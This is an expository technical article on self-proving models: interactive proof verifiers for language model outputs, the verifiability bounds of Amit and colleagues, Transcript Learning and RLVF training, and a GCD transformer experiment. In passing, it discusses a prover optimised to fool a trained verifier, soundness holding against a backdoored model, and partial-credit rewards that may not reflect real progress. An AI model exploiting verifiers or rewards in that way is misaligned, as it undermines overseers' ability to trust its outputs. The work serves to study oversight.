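### The protocols compared

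The table leaves out constants and, in most rows, the dependence on δ. "Fixed labels" means that an input always has the same label.

| Class | Distribution | Honest prover's access | Verifier's examples | Learning without a prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any class of VC dimension d | Any | Any, including full knowledge | At least √d/ε² | d/ε² examples |
| Unions of d intervals | Any | Random examples | √d/ε^2.5 | d/ε² examples |
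| Unions of d intervals | Any | Full description of the distribution | √d/ε² | d/ε² examples |
| Unions of k disjoint rectangles in n dimensions, n fixed | Any | Full description of the distribution | k^(6/7)·(log k)ⁿ, times a power of 1/ε | k/ε² examples |
| Parities with coefficients of at least γ | Uniform inputs, fixed labels | Membership queries | Polynomial in 1/γ | Membership queries polynomial in n and 1/γ |
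| AC⁰[2], within a power of log n of the best loss | Uniform inputs, fixed labels | Membership queries | Quasi-polynomial in n | Quasi-polynomial with membership queries; no such learner known with random examples |
| k-juntas | Uniform inputs, fixed labels | Membership queries | 2ᵏ times a polynomial in k/ε | k·2ᵏ·log n/ε² examples |
| Any finite class of VC dimension d | Any inputs, fixed labels | Unlimited computing power | log(1/δ)/ε labelled and d/ε² unlabelled | d/ε² labelled examples |
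| Parities, with a quantum prover | Uniform inputs, known total of squared coefficients | Quantum examples | Polynomial in n and 1/ε | No efficient method known with random examples |

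## 2024: Models that prove each output

PAC verification limits a hypothesis's average loss. In May 2024, Amit and colleagues circulated a paper that proposed proving each answer correct instead. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published it the following year as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025).

### The definition

The definition starts from a verifier V for a function F*, with soundness error s, and a distribution μ of inputs. The model receives an input x drawn from μ and outputs y. V then sends it questions one at a time, and the same model answers each of them. After the last answer, V accepts or rejects y. The model's *verifiability* with respect to V and μ is

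Pr[V accepts y after questioning the model],

where the probability covers the choice of x, the model's random choices and V's. A model is *β-self-proving* if its verifiability is at least β.

Suppose the input is a pair of graphs, and F* outputs yes if they are isomorphic and no otherwise. If the model outputs yes, V asks for the renaming and checks it. If the model outputs no, V runs 20 rounds of the coin-tossing test, which gives a soundness error of about one in a million. For a ring of six points and a pair of triangles, no is the correct output, but V accepts it only if the model also identifies which graph was shuffled in all 20 rounds.

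A person writes the verifier V, but the prover must be trained. In the slides *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026), a coauthor of the paper, proposes training a single model both to answer questions and to prove those answers correct.

### Two guarantees of different kinds

Soundness is a property of V alone. It holds for every input, every wrong output and every prover, so a mathematician can establish it before anyone has trained a model. It then applies to all later models, including one with a backdoor. (If V relies on an argument, "every prover" shrinks to every prover with limited computing power.)

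Verifiability is an average over a particular distribution of inputs, for a particular model and verifier. It has to be measured, then measured again if the model is retrained or users start asking different questions.

Amit and colleagues accept an average here because a trained model won't match the honest prover on every input. Classical proof systems also give no guarantee for a prover that is almost honest. If a model has an independent 1% chance of naming the wrong graph in each round, it passes all 20 rounds only 82% of the time.

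Suppose a model is 96%-self-proving on graphs with ten points, and a user gives it graphs with 100 points. Its verifiability might drop to almost zero. V would then reject nearly every answer, including the right ones, but it would still accept each wrong answer with probability at most one in a million. An ordinary model could lose just as much accuracy on the larger graphs, but the user would get its answers with no sign that they had become less reliable.

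### From verifiability to accuracy

A model with high verifiability must also be accurate, as long as s is small. Let α be the probability that the model's output is correct. V accepts a correct output with probability at most 1 and an incorrect one with probability at most s, so

β ≤ α · 1 + (1 − α) · s ≤ α + s,

and therefore α ≥ β − s. If V has a soundness error of 1% and accepts a model's outputs 96% of the time, the model is right at least 95% of the time. Keeping the factor (1 − α) gives a slightly better bound, α ≥ (β − s)/(1 − s), which is just under 96% here.

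The implication doesn't run the other way, since an accurate model may never have learned to produce proofs.

Measuring accuracy directly requires the correct outputs, but measuring verifiability doesn't, because the definition of verifiability depends on F* only through V. If someone ran V on 18,400 fresh inputs and it accepted 97% of the model's outputs, they could be 95% confident that the model's verifiability is at least 96%, and so that its accuracy is at least 95%. This is useful when correct answers are hard to obtain, which is often why people want the model in the first place.

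### Near misses and several right answers

The basic definition treats all wrong outputs alike. Amit and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a number x below a billion, where a user may accept a nearly correct answer. Their general definition uses a loss ℓ(x, y) between 0 and 1 and a threshold λ. Completeness applies to outputs with a loss of 0, and soundness to outputs with a loss above λ.

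In the prime-counting example, the loss can be the size of the error divided by a billion. A user who tolerates an error of 1,000 sets λ to one millionth. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so an honest prover must be able to get 78,498 accepted, and no prover must be able to get 80,000 accepted with probability above s. V may accept or reject 78,600, which is wrong but within the tolerance, just as the verifier in an interactive proof of proximity may accept or reject a file that is close to having a property but doesn't have it. The same derivation as before shows that a β-self-proving model has a loss of at most λ with probability at least β − s.

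The general definition also covers questions with several right answers, since any number of outputs can have a loss of 0. If the task is to name a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91, both 7 and 13 are right. Some inputs may have no right answer, such as the prime 97, for which V should reject any output. If a tenth of the inputs are primes, no model can have a verifiability above 90% plus a tenth of s, unless the task also allows the answer "prime" and V can check it.

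### How often an accepted answer is wrong

The probability that an accepted answer is right depends on how often the model is right as well as on the soundness error, so a soundness error of 1% doesn't mean that this probability is 99%. The table shows the worst case for 100,000 questions at this soundness error, if the model proves all of its right answers and V accepts as many wrong ones as soundness allows.

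| Model's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | The same share if s is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90,000 | 100 | 0.11% | 1 in 9 million |
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 0.99% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 10,000 | 900 | 8.3% | 1 in 111,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 49.7% | 1 in 10,100 |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The verifier is the same in every row. A user can rely on an accepted answer from the 90% model for most purposes, but an accepted answer from the 1% model is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, even though V rejected 99% of that model's wrong answers.

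A user who doesn't know the model's accuracy can work from its verifiability. By the sharper bound above, the model is wrong with probability at most (1 − β)/(1 − s). V accepts at most a fraction s of those wrong answers, and it accepts a fraction β of all answers. So the share of accepted answers that are wrong is at most

s(1 − β) / ((1 − s)β).

With β = 96% and s = 1%, the bound is about one in 2,400. If β is no larger than s, the bound is at least 100% and rules nothing out, because a model that is always wrong could have the same verifiability.

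This share is again an average over μ, and a user's questions may come from a different distribution. A student who asks a model only the algebra questions he couldn't solve may be in the 1% row, even if the model gets 90% of all algebra questions right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, contrast soundness with *selective prediction*, in which a system answers some questions and declines the rest. Such methods can bound the error rate among the answered questions, but they need labelled data from the distribution the system will face. Soundness doesn't need this data because it bounds the chance of accepting each false claim separately.

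The simplest remedy is a much smaller s, though no value of s helps if the model is never right. In the last column of the table, only about one in 10,000 accepted answers is wrong, even for the 1% model.

### Repeated attempts and repeated checks

Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose verifier rejects an answer should either have the model generate another or find a better model. Generating another answer makes sense if the model is sometimes right on that input. If it is always wrong, every new attempt is another chance for V to make a mistake. With s = 1%, V accepts at least one of 100 wrong answers with a probability of up to

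1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Running the protocol several times on the *same* answer reduces the risk of a false acceptance, if V uses fresh randomness each time and accepts only when every run succeeds. A wrong answer passes all k runs with probability at most sᵏ. If s is 1%, three runs reduce this bound to one in a million, and 100 attempts at the same input then have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a false acceptance. In general, n attempts with k runs each carry a total risk of at most n·sᵏ, so a user who plans to make many attempts can choose a larger k.

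However, the user has to know n. If a company runs both the model and the verifier and passes on only accepted answers, its customers can't tell how many attempts each answer took.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied repeated attempts with a much weaker kind of verifier, *unit tests*, which run a program on a few chosen inputs. They had language models write at least 200 programs for each coding problem, kept the programs that passed the standard tests, and ran those on a larger set of hidden tests. The weaker a model was, the more of its passing programs failed the hidden tests, as in the table above.

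More attempts also raised the share of false passes, though only gradually for some models. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free.

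Repeating a unit test doesn't help, because the test uses no randomness. One of the wrong programs was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted fractions to whole numbers. The standard tests contained only whole numbers, so this program would pass them every time. For such a program, the tests' soundness error is 100% no matter how many times they are repeated. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument because proof checkers accept no false proofs, so additional attempts do no harm.

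### What repetition costs an imperfect prover

An honest prover passes every run, but a trained model may not. A model that names the wrong graph in 1% of rounds passes ten rounds 90% of the time and 20 rounds 82% of the time. Each additional round halves the soundness error but also lowers the model's verifiability.

V can reject fewer correct claims by allowing a few wrong answers. Suppose it runs 30 rounds and accepts if at most two answers are wrong. When the graphs are isomorphic, each answer has exactly a 1/2 chance of being right, so a false claim passes less than once in two million cases. That is less than half the soundness error with 20 rounds. When the graphs aren't isomorphic, the model with the 1% error rate now passes 99.7% of the time.

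Verification is harder when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes, the case that Zhang and colleagues analyse. If a single check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and a person carries it out correctly with probability at least c, the false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). In Freivalds' check of a matrix product, q is 1/2, so a person who does the arithmetic correctly 90% of the time misses an error in one round with a probability of up to 55%. Over 20 rounds, that probability falls to at most about six in a million. But if any slip in the arithmetic makes the person reject a correct product, that product passes all 20 rounds only 12% of the time.

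### What a rejection means

When V rejects an output, either the answer is wrong or the model failed to prove a right one. The second case can be common. Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers to a verifier with a soundness error of zero. One version was right on 98.8% of inputs, but V accepted only 60.3% of its outputs. About 97% of the outputs that V rejected were correct.

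These rejections are best read as a lack of proof, which leaves the user knowing roughly what they would have known without V. Treating them as evidence of error would mean discarding many good answers. A rejection doesn't establish the opposite claim either. If V rejects the answer that two graphs are not isomorphic, the user still needs a renaming before concluding that they are.

The user can also keep the answer and look for another prover. Soundness holds for every prover, so a second model or a conventional program may supply the proof that the first model couldn't.

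Verifiability doesn't distinguish a model's ability to find correct answers from its ability to prove them. A model with 60% Verifiability could be right 60% of the time and prove every right answer, or it could be nearly always right but often fail to prove its answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two abilities. A solver determines the answer, and a second model learns to present a solution that is easier to check but must reach the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. However, the verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and nobody has proved a bound on its soundness error.

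### When the verifier is also trained

That approach goes back to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which trained two neural networks together, a verifier that tries to answer correctly and a prover that always argues for the same answer. In one task, the prover argues that an image contains a blue plus sign. The networks learned a sensible protocol on their own, in which the prover sends the coordinates of a spot in the image and the verifier checks that spot and accepts if it finds a plus.

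A person could write a verifier for this task that is sound by construction, but the trained verifier has only been shown to behave like one on the images people have tried. Anil and colleagues tested their trained verifier by freezing it and optimising the prover's messages to fool it, and it held up well.

In their theory, the result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information. If both choose at the same time, they can end up in an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover. If the verifier chooses first, before it sees the problem, every equilibrium in their setting is complete and sound, although Hammond and Adam-Day later found that this does not hold for a wider range of strategies. Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Users can still measure how often such a verifier accepts a model's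 answers, but without a proven value of s, they cannot use β − s as a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

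## 2024 to 2026: Learning to prove from transcripts and from verdicts

A sound verifier V is of little use if the model cannot prove its answers, so the model must learn to do so. Amit and colleagues proposed two ways to teach this skill. In *Transcript Learning* (TL), the model learns to reproduce transcripts that V has already accepted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF), the model writes its own transcripts and learns from the ones V accepts.

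Both methods assume that the developers have V's code and can run it with little computation. Training a neural network involves calculating how a tiny change to each parameter would change a score. The developers can't do this directly with V's verdict, because V can be any efficient program and its yes or no doesn't change gradually. Both methods therefore differentiate only the probabilities the model gives to its own words.

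### Transcript Learning, step by step

A language model writes one *token* at a time, such as a word or a digit. Its parameters, a long list of numbers θ, determine the probability of each possible next token. TL starts with every parameter at zero and goes through N transcripts, one at a time:

1. Draw an input x and an accepted transcript for it, which consists of the correct output, V's questions and the answers V accepted.
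2. For each token s that the prover wrote, run the model on x and everything before s in the transcript. Let αₛ be the probability the model gives to this token.
3. Compute dₛ, the gradient of log αₛ, which is the direction in parameter space that raises log αₛ fastest.
4. Multiply all the αₛ together, add up all the dₛ, and update θ to θ + λ · (product of the αₛ) · (sum of the dₛ), where λ is a small number called the learning rate.

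TL returns the average of the parameter settings it passed through. The model reads V's questions, but TL doesn't train it to write them.

To see what step 4 achieves, suppose V asks the model the same questions as in the transcript. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it gives exactly the same answers is the product of the αₛ. If a transcript has three prover tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model reproduces it with probability 0.36. The model's *agreement*, A(θ), is the average of this probability over all inputs and transcripts.

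The gradient of any positive function f is f times the gradient of log f. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

gradient of (product of the αₛ) = (product of the αₛ) · (sum of the dₛ).

The right-hand side is the direction of TL's update, so the update, averaged over inputs and transcripts, points along the gradient of A(θ). Amit and colleagues prove this in their gradient lemma for TL.

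Agreement is a lower bound on verifiability because V accepts whenever the model gives the same answers as an accepted transcript to the same questions. V may also accept other answers, so verifiability can be higher than agreement.

Ordinary language-model training uses the same sum of dₛ without the product, and so maximises the average logarithm of the probability. If the average of −log(product of the αₛ) is L, verifiability is at least e^(−L), so an L of 0.05 guarantees just over 95%. The product matters most at the start of training. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a transcript of ten, a model that guesses uniformly has a product of 10⁻²⁰, so the update in step 4 is almost zero. Without the product, the model takes a full step from the first transcript.

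### Where the transcripts come from

If V's protocol is doubly efficient, developers can run the honest prover on as many inputs as they like and record the conversations. The inputs should come from the same distribution as the users' questions.

When no efficient prover exists, developers can sometimes start from the solution and construct a problem to fit it. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where some schemes need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard in general, but developers can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, the factors 2, 2, 3 and 5 multiply to 60, and 61 is prime. Finding a prime of about 600 digits this way should take several hundred quick attempts. The prime is then the input, with the factors as the proof.

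Problems made this way can differ from the ones users will ask about. If the generator multiplies only small factors, the model is never trained on a prime p for which p − 1 has a large prime factor, although most large primes are like that. The model may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of the task. Adam Kalai published a simple way to draw uniformly random numbers along with their factors in 2003, which provides a remedy in this example, but many other problems have no known equivalent.

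### The convergence theorem

Amit and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, TL produces a model with an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε from

N ≥ 4 · C² · B_Norm² · B_Lip² / ε²

transcripts. The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of accepted transcripts.
- C is the largest number of tokens the prover writes in one transcript, including the output.
- B_Norm limits how far a good parameter setting θ* may be from zero, where training starts. At θ*, the agreement must be at least 1 − ε/2.
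- B_Lip limits the length of each gradient dₛ, and so how quickly any token's log-probability can change as the parameters change.
- ε is the shortfall from perfect verifiability that the developers will tolerate.

The theorem also requires A(θ) to be *concave*, which means that the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower one.

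With C = 10, B_Norm = 10, B_Lip = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4 · 100 · 100 · 1/0.01, or 4 million transcripts, for an expected verifiability of 90%. Raising this to 99% takes 400 million transcripts. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects B_Norm. A network with 6.25 million weights of typical size 0.02 is at a distance of 50 from zero, which would raise the requirement from 4 million transcripts to 100 million.

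The formula follows from a standard result on gradient ascent with noisy steps. If no update is longer than G before it is multiplied by λ, the average parameter setting falls short of the best one by at most B_Norm · G/√N in expectation. In TL, the product of the αₛ is at most 1 and the sum has at most C terms of length at most B_Lip, so G is at most C · B_Lip. Setting this bound to ε/2 gives the formula. The other ε/2 allows for θ* being imperfect.

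The guarantee is an average over training runs, so a single run can turn out worse. With ε = 0.1, a run has at most a 20% chance of ending with verifiability below 50%. Developers can estimate the trained model's verifiability by running V on fresh inputs, and repeat the training if necessary.

### Why short proofs help

The bound grows with the square of C, so if nothing else changes, doubling the prover's output from 10 tokens to 20 raises the bound from 4 million transcripts to 16 million. A longer proof also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, as extra rounds do in the graph test.

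A proof can be much shorter if it refers to lemmas by name instead of writing them out at each use. Suppose a theorem uses one lemma twice, that lemma uses another one twice, and so on for 20 levels. Written out in full, the proof contains over a million copies of the last lemma, but a proof that uses names proves each of the 20 lemmas only once. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) compares models that imitate proofs in these two formats. When proofs reuse lemmas this way, the number of training examples that provably suffices is exponentially larger for proofs written out in full. Both numbers are upper bounds, so a model trained on the long proofs might need fewer examples than that.

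### Concavity can hold only in part of the space

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that agreement isn't generally concave for deep networks. They don't mention that the condition, taken literally, fails for every model that training could improve, because a function with values between 0 and 1 can be concave over the whole parameter space only if it is constant. Suppose the agreement is 0.9 at one parameter setting and 0.8 at another, one unit away. A concave function must keep falling at least as steeply in the same direction, so ten units from the first setting the agreement would be −0.1 or lower, which is impossible for a probability.

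The theorem therefore makes sense only for a bounded region that contains θ* and every parameter setting that training visits, including the starting point. TL has no step that keeps the parameters inside such a region. In the example with 4 million transcripts, each step is at most 0.005 long, but the steps could cover a total distance of 20,000, while θ* is at most ten units from the start. The usual remedy is to move the parameters back to the nearest point of the region whenever they leave it, which leaves the bound unchanged if the region is convex.

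The region may also exclude the early part of training. In a toy model where one parameter sets the probability of each of ten tokens through a sigmoid function, agreement is concave only where its value is above about 39%.

The logarithm of this toy model's agreement, however, is concave everywhere. Amit and colleagues don't use the logarithm, but the same proof works for it. If the token scores are linear functions of the parameters, training without the product reaches an expected verifiability of 1 − ε with the same N, as long as L is at most ε/2 at θ*. The theorem would then hold over the whole space for simple models. The scores in a deep network are not linear in its parameters, so the gap remains for the models people use.

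### Many valid proofs

The condition on θ* is also stricter than the main text suggests, and the paper doesn't discuss this either. The main text requires only a θ* at which V accepts the model with probability 1 − ε/2. The full theorem in the appendix requires an *agreement* of 1 − ε/2, and the proof depends on this. High agreement is possible only if nearly every input has one transcript that the generator almost always produces.

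For example, there are 12 correct ways to rename the points of one ring of six so that it becomes another. If the honest prover picks one at random, no model can predict the prover's choice more than one time in 12. A model that always gives a correct renaming has a verifiability of 100% but an agreement of at most 8.3%, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Developers can avoid this by having the honest prover follow a fixed rule, such as choosing the renaming that comes first alphabetically, but an arbitrary rule may be harder to learn than the task itself. TL may also work well without the theorem, because a model maximises its agreement with the generator by choosing the most common transcript for each input, and V accepts that transcript.

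Maximum likelihood, the method without the product, can fail in a different way. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies a learner that is shown correct answers but not told which other answers are also correct. Suppose there are two possible answer keys, one with 101 answers and one with 100, that share a single answer. The learner must choose between two models, each of which picks uniformly from one key. If the demonstrator always gives the shared answer, maximum likelihood selects the model for the shorter key, because that model gives the shared answer with probability 1/100 rather than 1/101. If the longer key is the right one, the selected model is wrong 99% of the time, however many demonstrations the learner sees. A self-proving model's developers could discover this quickly by running V on its answers.

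A verifier also makes it practical to let a model try more than once. According to *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026), a model that is scored on the best of at least two answers can come within ε of the demonstrator's success rate after a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε. This holds even if the demonstrator makes mistakes. Halving ε doubles the number of demonstrations, whereas it quadruples the number in the theorem for TL.

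### Learning from verdicts

RLVF needs no honest prover. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw an input x and let the model write an output.
2. Run V's code to produce each question, and let the model answer it.
3. If V rejects, leave the parameters as they are. If V accepts, add λ times the sum of the dₛ for all the tokens the model wrote.

Computing the gradients costs more than generating text, so it helps that rejected transcripts don't need any.

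The derivation starts from the model's verifiability, which for a given input is the sum of the probabilities of all the transcripts V would accept. Each of these probabilities is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probability that V asks those questions. Only the model's part depends on θ, so the gradient of each term is again the transcript's probability times the sum of the dₛ. Adding up these terms gives the average, over transcripts the model actually generates, of

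(1 if V accepts, 0 if V rejects) · (sum of the dₛ).

RLVF's update therefore follows the gradient of verifiability, whereas TL follows the gradient of a lower bound. The update no longer contains the product of the αₛ because the model already generates likely transcripts more often. This is the *policy gradient* method from reinforcement learning, with V's verdict as the reward. The derivation doesn't use soundness, so it also applies to the checkers without proven soundness that companies use to train large models.

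RLVF can learn from any proof V accepts, including one the honest prover would never write. If each input has only one acceptable transcript, agreement equals verifiability, and TL and RLVF make the same update on average. TL then takes a small step for every transcript, while RLVF takes a larger step each time V accepts the model's proof.

### Why the model must already prove something

RLVF cannot improve a model that never produces an accepted transcript. A model that guesses uniformly among 100 tokens, when the only valid proof is ten tokens long, succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. Even a model that succeeds more often improves slowly at first. In a toy model with one parameter and a small learning rate, going from 0.1% to 0.2% verifiability takes about ten times as many attempts as going from 1% to 2%.

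Amit and colleagues therefore suggest training a model with TL until it can prove some of its answers, then improving it with RLVF.

Training a weak starting model also requires a verifier with a very small soundness error. If the soundness error is 1% and the model is right only 1% of the time, nearly half the answers V accepts may be wrong, and RLVF would reinforce those mistakes. Repeating each check with fresh randomness prevents most of these false acceptances.

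### What is known about sample complexity

Amit and colleagues gave no convergence theorem for RLVF. In a lecture on 19 March 2026, Paradise announced joint work with Nicolas Flammarion on how many samples such training needs (lecture notes by Zhao and Kang, 2026, *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*). No published result from it has been found. Paradise also asked whether a single number, like the VC dimension in ordinary learning, determines how many samples it takes to learn to prove.

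Results on related problems suggest what an answer might depend on. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses learners that receive a reward only at the end of H steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its algorithm needs about C_cov · H³/ε² attempts, where the coefficient C_cov measures how hard it is for one set of attempts to cover everything a learner might do. For ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 times C_cov. If a model could write any string of tokens, C_cov could be as large as the number of possible strings, and the bound would be useless. The algorithm also differs from RLVF.

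A model can learn the individual steps of a proof from a final verdict if right steps raise the chance of acceptance enough. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) tracks the odds against the model choosing the right step. If an update raises the score of the right step by at least β more than that of any wrong one, these odds shrink by a factor of at least 1 + β. Suppose a proof has ten steps, the model initially gets each right half the time, and β is at least 0.1 at every update. The model starts by getting all ten steps right about once in 1,000 attempts, and after 49 updates V accepts at least 90% of its proofs. β can also be negative, in which case the guarantee does not hold.

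Other results show how training depends on the starting model. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, divide the number of tokens a model may write by the average number it needs to reach its first correct solution. A model that needs 10,000 tokens on average but may write only 1,000 has a ratio of 0.1. As the ratio approaches zero, the number of samples needed for training becomes extremely large. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, similarly find that rewarding the final outcome is an inefficient way to teach answers the starting model almost never gives, and that rewarding individual steps can overcome this.

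Easier problems may help a model get started. *The Implicit Curriculum* (Huang, Wen and Chi, 2026) shows that, on certain multi-step tasks, a model trained on a mixture of difficulties learns the easy problems first, which makes harder ones learnable. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) analyses a method that trains several models with a verifier's help and combines them. The method needs about d/ε problems, up to logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of what the model has to learn. This count doesn't include calls to the verifier.

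*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) avoids the problem of multiple proofs by counting a prover as successful on a theorem if it writes any correct proof. It assumes that the class of provers contains a perfect one and has limited Rademacher complexity, and that the learner has a proof of every training theorem. Under these assumptions, the prover that does best on the training theorems also does well on new ones. The analysis leaves open whether gradient training would find that prover.

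### Feedback before the final verdict

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that a checker for individual steps can strengthen a weak model by letting it retry the steps it gets wrong. A model that writes the right next step with a probability of 10% completes a ten-step proof once in ten billion attempts. If the model can check each step and retry until it is right, it needs about 100 attempts at single steps.

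Their checker learns from an expert's corrections, so they limit how many wrong steps it may accept during learning instead of proving it sound in advance. A limit of zero is possible but can make the checker reject far more correct steps. A hand-written V that is proved sound needs no examples. But Balcan and colleagues note that when a checker learns from random examples, ensuring that it never accepts a wrong proof can take a number of examples proportional to the number of candidate checkers, which could be in the billions.

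Some hand-written verifiers could also give feedback on each step. In the 20-round test for telling two graphs apart, a model that names the wrong graph in 10% of rounds passes only 12% of the time. RLVF would discard the other 88% of its transcripts, although most of the answers in them are right. Since the developers run V themselves, they could reward each round separately.

Partial credit works less well when it rewards something other than progress towards a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), an MIT thesis, describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model received some credit for programs that compiled but failed verification. Its rewards rose quickly over about 200,000 verifier calls, but the thesis cautions that this alone doesn't show that the model got better at writing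 verified programs.

### Annotated transcripts

The honest prover's messages are usually as short as possible, which can make them hard to predict. A proof about two numbers might consist of two other numbers that take a dozen steps of arithmetic to find. In *annotated* Transcript Learning, a program called the annotator adds some of these steps to each transcript, and the model learns to write them before the proof. When the model is in use, another simple program, the extractor, removes the steps and passes only the proof to V.

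Annotation can't weaken soundness, because V receives the same kind of message as before and soundness holds for every prover, including a model combined with an extractor. Soundness guarantees nothing about the working, since V never reads it. RLVF can also train a model on annotated answers, and the model may then change its working in any way that still leads to an accepted proof.

The extra steps count towards C, because the model has to learn them too. If they lengthen the prover's messages from 10 tokens to 40, the bound on the number of transcripts rises 16-fold, unless the easier steps bring a good parameter setting closer to the starting parameters. If that cuts B_Norm to a quarter, the two effects cancel. In the experiment by Amit and colleagues, annotation raised verifiability from 60.3% to 96%, so message length is not the only thing that matters.

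An annotator needs about as much computing power as the honest prover because it has to work out the steps. This limits the use of annotation for problems that developers build backwards from their solutions. For example, a developer who multiplies primes to get p − 1 knows its factors without having factored it, so they have no steps to show the model.

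## 2024 to 2025: A small transformer that proves greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested their training methods on finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. Euclid's algorithm does this by repeated division. Dividing 212 by 159 leaves a remainder of 53, and dividing 159 by 53 leaves no remainder, so the GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. François Charton had already trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to output the GCD. Amit and colleagues wanted a transformer that could also prove its answer.

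### Two integers as a proof

The proof consists of two integers, z₀ and z₁, called *Bézout coefficients*. If the inputs are x₀ and x₁ and the prover claims that their GCD is y, the verifier V accepts if

z₀ · x₀ + z₁ · x₁ = y

and y divides both x₀ and x₁. For 212 and 159, the prover claims 53 and sends 1 and −1. V computes 212 − 159 = 53 and checks that 53 goes into 212 four times and into 159 three times. Paradise uses 92 and 78 as an example in his slides. The prover claims 2 and sends −11 and 13, V computes −1,012 + 1,014 = 2, and both inputs are even.

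The verifier uses the sum to reject claims that are too small and the divisions to reject claims that are too large. Suppose a prover claims that the GCD of 92 and 78 is 4. It can double the coefficients to −22 and 26 to get a sum of 4, but 4 doesn't divide 78. If it claims 1 instead, the divisions work, but multiples of 92 and 78 always add up to an even number, so no coefficients give a sum of 1. A claim of 51 for 212 and 159 fails both checks, because 51 divides neither number and every possible sum is a multiple of 53.

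In general, a number that divides both inputs can't be larger than their GCD, and every weighted sum of the inputs is a multiple of their GCD. The GCD is therefore the only positive number that passes both checks. V must also reject negative claims, a condition the paper leaves implicit. Otherwise −53 would pass with the coefficients −1 and 1. V uses no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer, so its soundness error is zero. Completeness holds because Bézout coefficients always exist, and an extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds them.

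### The model and its training

The model is a GPT-style transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Amit and colleagues trained it from scratch only on GCD problems. They drew the inputs from 1 to 10,000 so that numbers with one, two, three and four digits were about equally common, which made small numbers much more frequent than in a uniform draw.

The model reads and writes numbers in base 210, with one token per digit. In this base, 212 has the digits 1 and 2, and numbers up to 10,000 have at most two digits. Each number also has a token for its sign and another to mark its end. The answer and proof for 212 and 159 take nine tokens, and no pair takes more than 12.

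For Transcript Learning (TL), the honest prover was the extended Euclidean algorithm. The model trained for 100,000 iterations on batches of 1,024 transcripts, about 100 million in total, drawn from a dataset of about 10 million. A run of this length took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor. Amit and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Their convergence theorem assumes plain gradient steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the theorem's bound is accurate.

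They then tested each model on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved to V |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| TL | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| TL, then Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated TL | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points for the 60.3% and about one for the 96.0%, so the differences in verifiability are far too large to be due to chance. The three models that learned to prove are about equally accurate, with between 11 and 14 wrong answers each. The model that learned only to answer got two wrong, so learning to prove may have slightly reduced accuracy.

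### Why the right answer is easier than the proof

The model trained with plain TL proved 603 of its answers. Another 385 answers were correct, but V rejected the coefficients the model sent with them. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a model can learn to answer correctly without learning to prove its answers. The answers-only model is weaker evidence because its training did not include sending coefficients.

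The choice of task probably explains much of the gap. A model that always answered 1 would be right for about two thirds of the input pairs. Base 210 also helps. Because 210 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the last digit of a number in that base shows whether it is divisible by each of these four primes, just as the last decimal digit shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5. For about 98% of the pairs, the GCD has no other prime factors. A model can therefore find most GCDs from patterns in the digits, without doing anything like Euclid's algorithm.

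The coefficients have no such shortcut, and a small change in the input can change the whole proof. Extended Euclid gives 1 and −1 for 212 and 159, but 52 and −69 for 211 and 159.

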